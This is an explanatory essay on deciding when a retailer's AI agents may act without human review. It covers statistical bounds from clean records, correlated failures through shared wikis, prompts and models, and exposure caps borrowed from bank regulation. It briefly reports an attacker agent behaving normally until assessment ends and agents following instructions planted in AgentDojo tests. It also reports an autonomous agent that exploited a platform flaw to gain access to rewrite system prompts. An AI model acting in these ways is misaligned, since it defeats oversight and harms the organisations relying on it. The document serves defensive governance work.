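Taneja and Weber (2026) apply the exact version of this rule to promotion in *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action*. They calculate that ten clean approvals can't rule out a 25.9% failure rate. An organisation that tolerates a 5% failure rate needs 59 clean approvals in a row, and one that tolerates 2% needs 149.

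In this design, each rejection resets the count to zero, but an agent that fails 5% of the time would still eventually reach 59 approvals in a row by luck, after 392 actions on average. The 95% confidence applies to a single attempt at a clean run, not to repeated attempts until one succeeds.

Taneja and Weber also point out that people reviewed the decisions in the record, and that promotion removes this review. If reviewers were stopping the bad refunds, the clean record is evidence of their skill as well as the agent's. Taneja and Weber know of no way to separate the two using the record alone.

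### How 3,000 refunds can be worth 144

The retailer's refunds were not independent. Suppose they came in 30 weekly batches of 100, and all the agents in a batch read the same snapshot of the refund index. An error in the snapshot could then make many of that week's refunds wrong.

Statisticians adjust for this kind of clustering by calculating an effective sample size, which is the number of independent observations that the correlated ones are worth. For n observations in batches of m, with a correlation of ρ between any two in the same batch, it is

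n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

If ρ is 0.2, a value chosen only for illustration, the denominator is 20.8 and the 3,000 refunds provide about as much evidence as 144 independent ones. Using 144 in the rule of three raises the bound from 0.1% to about 2.1%.

| Correlation within a batch | Effective sample size | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 0.05 | 504 | 0.6% |
| 0.2 | 144 | 2.1% |
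| 0.5 | 59 | 5.1% |
| 1 | 30 | 10% |

Handling more refunds in the same weeks would add little evidence. If the agent handled 1,000 a week instead of 100, with the same correlation of 0.2, the effective sample size would rise only from 144 to 149.

Combining the two formulas is an approximation. The effective sample size measures how much an average varies, but the rule of three relies on the chance of seeing no failures, which depends on how the correlation arises. If a faulty snapshot spoils about a fifth of the week's refunds and a sound one spoils none, calculating the bound directly also gives 2.1%.

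The bound depends heavily on how failures are correlated. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) uses a model in which a group of agents has one common outcome with probability ρ, and otherwise each agent succeeds or fails independently. If the refunds in a batch followed this model, the bound would be only 0.13%, because refunds would be independent in four-fifths of the batches. Wiki errors usually spoil only some of a week's refunds, so 2.1% is the safer figure for the retailer.

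A clean record can't show which correlation to use, since it contains no failures to compare. The retailer could estimate the correlation from tests or from an earlier period when refunds went wrong. Without either, it can calculate the bound for several correlations, as in the table, and see whether the promotion would still be acceptable at the higher ones.

### Counting weeks instead of actions

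To judge how often the wiki itself goes wrong, the retailer has to count snapshots. Each of the 30 weekly snapshots was either sound or faulty, so the record contains 30 observations. Assuming reviewers would have noticed a faulty snapshot, the upper bound on the probability of a fault in any week is 3/30, or about 10%. The bound would be the same whether agents had paid 300 refunds or 300,000. Reducing it to 1% would take 299 clean weeks, or almost six years.

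Even 30 may be too high. If employees edited the wiki in only six of those weeks, there were only six opportunities for an edit to introduce an error. Six clean updates can't rule out a fault rate of 39% per update.

Refunds, price changes and customer messages all use the wiki. If they use the same weekly snapshots, 30 weeks of records from all three classes cover only 30 snapshots, so the retailer can't add the records together and claim 90 weeks of evidence with a bound of 3.3%.

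If the wiki has a fault in 5% of weeks, and any fault would show up in all three classes, there is a 21% chance that 30 weeks will pass without one, leaving all three records clean. If each class had its own independent wiki with the same fault rate, the chance of three clean records would be only 1%. The three records don't confirm one another when the classes share a wiki, because all three could be clean through the same lucky run.

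The extra classes do make faults easier to notice. A wrong date that a refund reviewer overlooks may stand out in a message to a customer. The retailer can therefore be more confident that the 30 weeks were clean, even though the extra classes add no weeks to the record.

Experiments also show how little a second agent may add. In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026), two agents running on the same model both failed in 90% of the missions in which at least one failed. If their failures had been independent, the figure would have been about 24%. The association between failures was weaker but still strong when the models came from different vendors. It also appeared when the agents couldn't see each other's work, so mistakes passed between them don't explain it. However, each agent failed in almost 40% of missions, so the percentages may not apply to agents that rarely fail.

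*The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026), which concerns groups of agents that jointly approve risky changes, recommends that organisations "count fault-separated epistemic paths, not agent instances". For the retailer's records, this means counting separate sources of evidence.

Shared dependencies can also make promotion mistakes cluster. Taneja and Weber warn that an organisation making 100 separate promotion decisions at 95% confidence should expect about five to be wrong. If the classes are independent, those mistakes will probably surface one at a time. If all 100 depend on one wiki that happened to be sound during the trial period, many of the promotions could prove wrong in the same week.

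### Why a quiet period doesn't rule out an attack

The rule of three assumes that future weeks will resemble past ones. This may be roughly true of typos in a wiki, but attackers choose when to act. If nobody tried to plant a false page during the 30 weeks, the record provides no evidence of how agents would respond to one. Promotion may also make an attack more attractive, because a person no longer checks the refund before the money leaves.

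Singh (2026) proves in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* that no finite assessment can exclude an attacker who behaves normally until the assessment ends. Better statistics can't remove this limit, but monitoring after promotion can reduce the damage if the organisation can withdraw permission. In one of Singh's experiments, such monitoring cut security violations from 12 to 3.8 per 24 opportunities, although the agents also carried out fewer tasks.

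### Can tests and a supplier's history fill the gap?

Instead of waiting six years for more evidence, the retailer can put errors into a test copy of the wiki, as it did to check its dependency graph, and see whether its controls stop the resulting wrong refunds. If they do so for all 59 errors it tries, the retailer can be 95% confident that at most 5% of such errors would get through.

The retailer can then combine the test with its record. If the wiki has a fault in at most 10% of weeks, and at most 5% of faults lead to wrong refunds, wrong refunds from this cause occur in at most 0.5% of weeks. Confidence in the combined figure is at least 90% instead of 95%, because either bound could be wrong. The retailer would need about 600 clean weeks, or more than 11 years, to reach a bound of 0.5% through observation alone.

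This is a strong case for testing, but it holds only if the planted errors are at least as hard to catch as real ones. If one employee invents all 59, and most are wrong dates, they may be worth far fewer than 59 independent tests. We would also learn little from them about how agents handle a page with a missing paragraph.

*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) examines a similar problem in tests for dangerous abilities. Evaluators start an agent at prepared points in a long task and check whether it can complete the next step. A test with no successes is reassuring only if the agent is no more likely to succeed in real use than from those starting points. The researchers call this the transport assumption and note that the test doesn't check it.

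The conclusion also depends on whether the agent keeps its progress after a failure. In one of their examples, an agent fails all ten attempts at each of four steps. If every failure sends it back to the beginning, these results show with 97.5% confidence that it has at most a 1% chance of completing the whole task within 169 attempts. If it keeps its progress, the same results support that claim for only ten attempts.

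Testing during live work can narrow the gap between test conditions and real use. The AWS design adds to an agent's normal traffic a few planted cases with known correct responses. For refunds, the correct answer has to come from the manager who set the deadline, because an answer copied from the wiki would contain the same error. Hsu and colleagues also want each test result to state how the test's data, tools and permissions differed from those in real use.

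A supplier's history can lengthen the record. If the retailer's supplier can show it has sent 520 weekly price files without an unannounced change of units, the bound on that fault falls to about 0.6% a week. But the supplier may not have recorded every fault its customers noticed, and its history doesn't show how the retailer's agents would respond to one. Hsu and colleagues accept a vendor's assessment as supporting evidence, but not as a substitute for evidence about the agent as the organisation has set it up.

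A supplier's large number of customers may add less evidence than it seems to. If a model provider's billion successful requests all ran on one version of the model, they would provide little evidence about the next update. To judge that update, the retailer would need to know how many earlier updates the provider had made and how many had caused trouble for work like the retailer's own.

Sharing does make some of this evidence easier to collect. If the retailer tests how well employees catch mistakes before they publish a wiki page, the result applies to refunds, price changes and customer messages. Hsu and colleagues argue similarly that, on a platform, one independent assessment can cover the part that all the agents share. The retailer would still have to test how each class responds to a faulty page, since refund agents might question an impossible date that pricing agents accept.

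## How should overlap count in a decision to promote an action class?

The retailer's refund and message agents now work without prior review, and the head of pricing wants the same for price changes. The pricing agents have a good record, but they read the same policy wiki as the other two, so promoting them would increase how much the retailer could lose from one wrong page.

The retailer's managers have estimated the worst credible loss from each action class, meaning the most that a fault could realistically cost before somebody noticed it. They put it at $40,000 for refunds, $30,000 for customer messages, $150,000 for price changes and $200,000 for stock orders. The exposure to a dependency is the sum of these figures for every unreviewed class that relies on it. All four classes use the base prompt, but only refunds and customer messages are unreviewed today, so the exposure to it is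 $70,000. That would rise to $220,000 if price changes also went unreviewed, and to $420,000 if stock orders did too.

### Four possible rules

The strictest rule is to refuse promotion whenever a fault in one dependency could cause failures in two action classes that run without review. This rule requires a dependency register but no estimates of loss or probability. But all four of the retailer's classes run on one language model, so only one of them could run without review. The retailer would have to put refunds or messages back under review, although a fault in both would cost less than half as much as a fault in price changes alone. Refusal makes more sense for a few combinations that an organisation could never accept, such as one credential that can delete both a database and its backups.

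A second option is to ask for more evidence as the overlap grows. This fits existing promotion schemes, and the retailer can work out how much more it needs. After n clean weeks, the rule of three puts the weekly chance of a fault at no more than about 3/n. If a fault would cost E, and the retailer will tolerate an expected loss of L a week, it needs

n ≥ 3E/L

Thirty clean weeks limit the expected loss to $7,000 a week when $70,000 is at stake on the base prompt. Keeping the same limit takes 94 clean weeks if price changes run unreviewed, and 180 (about three and a half years) if stock orders do too. Testing with planted errors can shorten the wait. But this evidence only makes a loss less likely, not smaller, so the retailer could still lose $220,000 in week 95.

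The retailer could instead cap its exposure to any one dependency, say at $250,000. Under that cap, it could promote price changes but couldn't also promote stock orders. Unlike outright refusal, a cap allows small overlaps. But it doesn't account for how likely each dependency is to fail, so a carefully tested account gets the same limit as a wiki that any employee can edit. It also relies on loss estimates that may be wrong.

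Finally, the retailer could record the overlap and leave the decision to its managers. This takes little work, and it may be reasonable while nobody has good data on how often agents fail together. A manager may also know things no formula would include, such as that a supplier is about to change its system. But managers usually approve one class at a time, often for someone with a deadline, and each approval adds a modest amount to a total overlap that nobody has agreed to.

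The retailer could also combine the rules, using a cap for most decisions, requiring evidence from every class within the cap, refusing the few ruinous combinations outright, and keeping judgement for exceptions.

### How banks limit connected loans

Bank regulation offers a precedent for adding up losses that share a cause. The Basel Committee's *Large exposures* standard aims to keep any single borrower's sudden failure from endangering a bank's survival. Ordinary capital rules don't guard against this, because they assume a bank has so many small loans that no single one matters.

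A bank's exposure to one borrower is limited to 25% of its Tier 1 capital, which is mainly shareholders' money and retained profits. A bank with $100 million of this capital can therefore lend one borrower up to $25 million. Suppose it lends $10 million each to three builders. Each loan is within the limit, but all three builders get most of their money from the same fund and couldn't replace that funding. The Basel Committee treats them as a single borrower, so the bank's exposure is $30 million, which is over the limit.

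The bank can count two closely related borrowers separately only if it shows its supervisor that one could find other customers or funding in time. The retailer could likewise count two action classes together unless somebody shows that a fault in the shared part would leave one of them unharmed.

Open Risk Manual's *Large Exposures Framework* gives an intuitive reason for the 25% figure, which is that four separate borrowers would have to fail before the bank ran out of capital. By that reasoning, a $250,000 cap would suit a retailer that could lose $1 million and stay in business. A weakness, according to the same page, is that the limit doesn't account for simultaneous losses elsewhere in the bank. The retailer has that problem too, because a thief who steals the service account's key may also have changed the wiki.

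The analogy is weakest on measurement. Exposure values generally come from a bank's accounts, according to the Bank for International Settlements' summary *Large exposures standard* (2022). A bank knows it has lent $10 million, whereas the retailer can only estimate what a week of wrong prices would cost.

Agents also have no equivalent of capital, as Nagaraj and Lee argue. A bank can cover a bad loan with its own money, but no reserve can retrieve leaked customer records, and there is no agreed rate for converting leaks into dollars. The retailer's cap can therefore cover only financial losses. The retailer needs separate limits for other harms, such as a limit on the number of customer records one stolen credential could expose.

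The retailer can reduce its exposure by detecting mistakes earlier, because an agent may repeat a mistake until somebody stops it. A bank lacks this advantage, since the size of a loan doesn't depend on how quickly the bank notices a default. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* calls for automated monitoring that can halt an agent or alert a person while the agent is working, especially when the stakes are high and the agent's actions are hard to reverse.

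### A shared account for agents' losses

The closest precedent among agents is a simulation in *The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi, 2026). Fifty purchasing agents can each place orders of up to $50,000, and their company tolerates $250,000 of exposure in a trading day. A warning of rising prices leads them all to buy at once. Although every order is within the per-order limit, total exposure averaged 2.4 times the company's tolerance, and it reached 48 times with a thousand agents.

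Mohammadi then added one account for the whole company. Before an order goes out, trusted software charges the account with a cautious estimate of the money the company couldn't recover, and refuses the order if the total would exceed the limit. All 300 simulated runs stayed within the company's tolerance, but the account let through only 14% of the orders during the rush. Halting the agents only after losses reached the limit worked less well, and when the losses were noticed late, they reached 2.2 times the tolerance.

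This account controls individual actions, while the retailer's cap controls which classes may act without review. The retailer could use both. Its cap adds up losses for each dependency instead of for the whole company, so classes that share no dependencies don't count toward the same total.

There is good reason to add the losses in full. Nagaraj and Lee give no discount for diversification when agents share a model, because the agents' failures may coincide almost completely. Mohammadi also examined records from AgentDojo, a set of tests in which attackers plant instructions for agents to find. The agents had different tasks, but on average 84% of those that met the same planted instruction took the same outside action.

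### Applying the cap to the retailer

The retailer's exposure to each shared dependency depends on which classes it promotes:

| Dependency | Refunds and messages | Adding price changes | Adding stock orders as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy wiki | $70,000 | $220,000 | $220,000 |
| Supplier feed | $0 | $150,000 | **$350,000** |
| Service account | $40,000 | $190,000 | **$390,000** |
| Base prompt | $70,000 | $220,000 | **$420,000** |
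| Language model | $70,000 | $220,000 | **$420,000** |

Price changes pass, but stock orders fail on every dependency they use. A single figure above $250,000 would have been enough to fail them. Separating stock orders from the other classes could lower each figure, if the retailer can show that the separation is real.

| Dependency | Remedy for stock orders | Largest exposure afterwards | Evidence needed |
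|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier feed | Take costs from a source with a different origin | $200,000 | A planted change of units in one source doesn't affect the class that uses the other |
| Service account | Open a separate, narrow account | $200,000 | Each key fails on the other classes' jobs, and no single file, administrator or broker exposes both |
| Base prompt | Write and release a separate prompt | $220,000 | An edit to one can't reach the other, and tests on past cases show few shared failures |
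| Language model | Use a different model | $220,000 | The two models rarely fail on the same cases |

The account is the easiest to separate convincingly, because the retailer can test what each key gives access to. The prompt is harder to separate, because the retailer has good reasons to keep its safety rules in one fragment that every prompt includes. If it does, exposure to that fragment would still be $420,000.

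A second model may not provide enough independence either. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* tested two agents working in parallel on models from different vendors. The odds that one agent failed were about 18 times higher when the other had failed, and this was the weakest link between failures in any arm of the study. The retailer would need its own test before counting the two models separately.

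Reducing the possible loss may be easier than separating the shared dependencies. The managers' estimates assume that a fault lasts for five working days, until it shows up in the weekly accounts. A fault would lose $40,000 a day on stock orders and $30,000 a day on price changes. If staff checked orders and prices every day, the exposure with all four classes unreviewed would fall to $140,000 for the base prompt and the model, $110,000 for the service account, $100,000 for the wiki and $70,000 for the feed.

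To rely on those figures, the retailer has to show that staff would find a fault within a day. It can test this by planting mistakes, and staff should check orders against past invoices and sales instead of the supplier feed. If an agent spends $200,000 on Monday morning, a check that evening is too late, so the ordering system would also need to limit the total that agents can spend in a day. A limit on each order wouldn't stop them from placing many.

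The retailer could also keep price changes and messages under review and promote stock orders alongside refunds, with $240,000 of exposure to the base prompt. That may be worth more to the business than automatic price changes.

### Which changes reopen a promotion

Safety engineers face a similar question when they want to reuse a component because it has worked well elsewhere. EEMUA's *Prior use* says they may if they have enough verifiable experience from very similar applications. The 61508 Association's *Proven-in-Use Policy* (2023) calls the requirements "very demanding". The minimum evidence includes records of hours of use and firmware revisions, and a system for collecting reliability data that distinguishes safe failures from dangerous ones.

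The past conditions must also match the new ones closely. If they differ in any way, engineers must show through analysis and testing that hidden design faults are unlikely enough, according to the IEC text reproduced on a support page from the automation equipment maker Omron. Engineers may use the component only for the functions and interfaces that meet the requirements.

An agent's record is similarly tied to the version of the base prompt that produced it, but a new revision need not send the retailer back to the start. Risknowlogy's *Use of Trusted and Verified Software Elements* recommends working out what a change could affect and repeating only the relevant tests. For the retailer, that could mean:

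| Change | Promotions to reopen |
|---|---|
| The provider updates the language model | Every unreviewed class |
| An engineer edits a fragment of the base prompt | Every unreviewed class whose prompt includes it |
| More employees get permission to edit the wiki | Refunds, price changes and messages |
| The service account gains a permission | Refunds, price changes and any unreviewed stock orders |
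| The supplier changes the format of its feed | Price changes and any unreviewed stock orders |

Ordinary wiki edits need a lighter process. If each one reopened three promotions, the retailer would rarely have any agents acting without review. An owner's approval and a staged release are enough for most edits. An edit that changes a rule agents apply also needs new tests.

Systems that track each agent separately can miss changes to what agents share. In AWS's design, a change to an agent's prompt, configuration or tools triggers a new round of tests before release. Retrieved documents aren't on that list, so the retailer would have to add them.

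A promotion may also need review even when no dependency has changed. If sales double in December, the worst credible loss from price changes could double to $300,000, which alone exceeds the cap. The retailer should recalculate its exposure before each busy season and whenever it promotes another class.

### Why one fault should demote several classes

Suppose a reviewer finds that refund agents have been following a wrong deadline in the wiki. Price changes and messages may still have clean records, but those records are weak evidence of safety now that the retailer knows about the fault.

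Under its *Airworthiness Directives* (2002), the US Federal Aviation Administration issues a legally binding order if it finds an unsafe condition in one product and that condition is likely to exist or develop in others of the same design. The retailer should similarly demote every action class that relies on the faulty dependency, then restore each one when somebody shows that it is unaffected or that the repair works.

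The demotion can be narrower if the evidence allows. If traces and tests show that price changes never use the faulty page, pricing agents can carry on. If nobody knows whether price changes use it, those agents should go back under review. Before promoting a class again, the retailer should also restart the count of clean weeks for the faulty part, even if that class made no mistakes.

### Who may grant exceptions

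The head of pricing shouldn't decide whether price changes may exceed the cap, because pricing would get the benefit while other departments shared the risk. Nagaraj and Lee suggest that specialists set the limit for each kind of harm, such as finance for money and the privacy office for data. A risk committee or the board would have to decide any trade-off between kinds of harm. There would also be some limits that nobody inside the organisation could waive for convenience.

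The Basel Committee requires breaches of the large-exposure limit to remain rare, and a bank must tell its supervisor about any breach immediately and correct it quickly. The retailer has no such supervisor, so it could send each request for an exception to a senior manager responsible for all four classes. The request should state the extra exposure, the reason and an expiry date.

It also helps to record exceptions separately instead of raising the cap. In Mohammadi's simulation, a person could approve a limited number of orders after the rush used up the budget. These approvals allowed 93% of later orders to go ahead and added $75,000 of exposure, which remained visible as an approved exception. If the retailer raised its cap to $325,000 instead, the next applicant would treat the higher figure as normal.

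### Are the loss estimates only guesses?

Some decisions depend less than others on the managers' loss estimates. The decision to promote price changes is sensitive to errors in them, because the exposure would exceed $250,000 if the true losses were 14% higher than estimated. The decision on stock orders is less sensitive, because the base prompt would pass with all four classes only if the true losses were about 40% lower than estimated.

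Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates. When Mohammadi set charges at half their proper value, the company exceeded its tolerance in 32% of runs without any warning from the account. Charges that were too high held up legitimate orders, which people would notice. It makes sense for the retailer to round its estimates up and correct them as evidence arrives.

Adding up separate estimates can also miss losses that increase one another, as when mistaken messages lead to more refund claims. In Mohammadi's simulation, a shared event that cut average recovery from 75% to 25% of a purchase's value caused excessive losses in 59% of runs, because the account had charged each order as if its loss were independent of the others.

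Attackers may cause much larger losses than accidents. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) describes an autonomous agent that exploited a flaw in an internal AI platform at the consultancy McKinsey and, within two hours, had the access needed to rewrite the platform's system prompts. An estimate for the retailer's base prompt should therefore include a hostile edit as well as a careless one.

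Enforcing a limit is the best way to deal with an uncertain estimate. The managers might not agree on how many bad refunds agents could pay in a day, but if the payment system refuses refunds beyond $8,000 a day, they know that five days of bad refunds can't cost more than $40,000.

### Splitting on paper

Any cap gives people a reason to make one dependency look like two. The retailer's head of purchasing could create a second key for the same account, copy the wiki under another name, or put the same instructions in a new prompt file.

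This has had serious consequences in banking. The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) censured Wyelands Bank, whose owner also controlled the GFG Alliance, a group of industrial companies. According to the PRA's *Final Notice* (2023), the bank failed to identify borrowers connected to GFG and exceeded the 25% limit in at least three of four sets of transactions. The PRA would have fined the bank £8.5 million if it had been able to pay.

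According to the PRA's *Final Notice* (2025), the borrowers weren't members of GFG, but GFG companies received some or all of the money, directly or indirectly. One borrower's owner had also been a director of a GFG company. A member of the bank's board who also worked for GFG gave instructions to record the director's resignation as predating the deal. The PRA found that the board member hadn't made sufficient inquiries about the date, and fined him £72,000 for this and two other failures of care.

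Tracing the money revealed more than the list of group members did. The retailer can do something similar by planting a fault in one of the supposedly separate parts and checking whether it affects both classes. The two parts should count as one until they pass this test, and someone other than the person who wants the class promoted should run it.

In 2018, Wyelands received £10 million as new capital that had come from one of its own loans, so the money offered no protection if the loan went bad. Likewise, a reviewer who checks refunds against the policy wiki offers no protection against errors in the wiki. If price reviewers also rely on the wiki, the retailer should include price changes in its exposure to the wiki even before promoting them.

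Dividing an action class into smaller ones is less of a threat because the cap still adds their losses together. In Mohammadi's simulation, attackers split a $1.5 million transfer into many small payments, and the shared account let through the same $459,000 however finely they divided it. Relabelling was more effective, and the company exceeded its tolerance in 77% of runs when attackers could pass off final transfers as refundable ones.

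### Human reviewers as a shared dependency

Keeping a class under review also carries risk. One team reviews the retailer's price changes and stock orders, and if its members stopped checking properly, the retailer could lose $350,000, which is more than the cap it applies to its software. Promoting price changes would reduce the retailer's exposure to the team to $200,000 but increase its exposure to the wiki and the base prompt.

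People may not notice that their checks have become ineffective. Wang and colleagues cite a study in which 36 people overseeing a coding agent were confident but missed hidden defects, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would expose a fault.

More review can reduce safety. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, modelled reviewers who become less reliable as their workload grows. In the model, reviewers let through a larger number of dangerous actions when they were sent every action than when they were sent only some. Turan assumed the effect of fatigue instead of measuring it in people, so the model doesn't show how many decisions the retailer's team can handle.

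Demoting several classes at once would severely strain that capacity. Suppose the team can properly review 200 decisions a day and has only 60 stock orders a day left to review after price changes are promoted. If a fault in the wiki then returns 20 refunds, 100 price changes and 300 messages a day to review, the team would face 480 decisions a day, 2.4 times what it can handle.

The retailer needs to decide in advance what will stop. If it pauses messages and sends customers a standard acknowledgement, the workload falls to 180 decisions a day. Reid and colleagues recommend setting a maximum load for each reviewer and pausing low-priority agents, slowing the work or adding staff when the load exceeds it. They also suggest testing reviewers with planted mistakes. The retailer should run this test at 180 decisions a day, because a team that catches every mistake among 60 decisions may miss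 several among 180.
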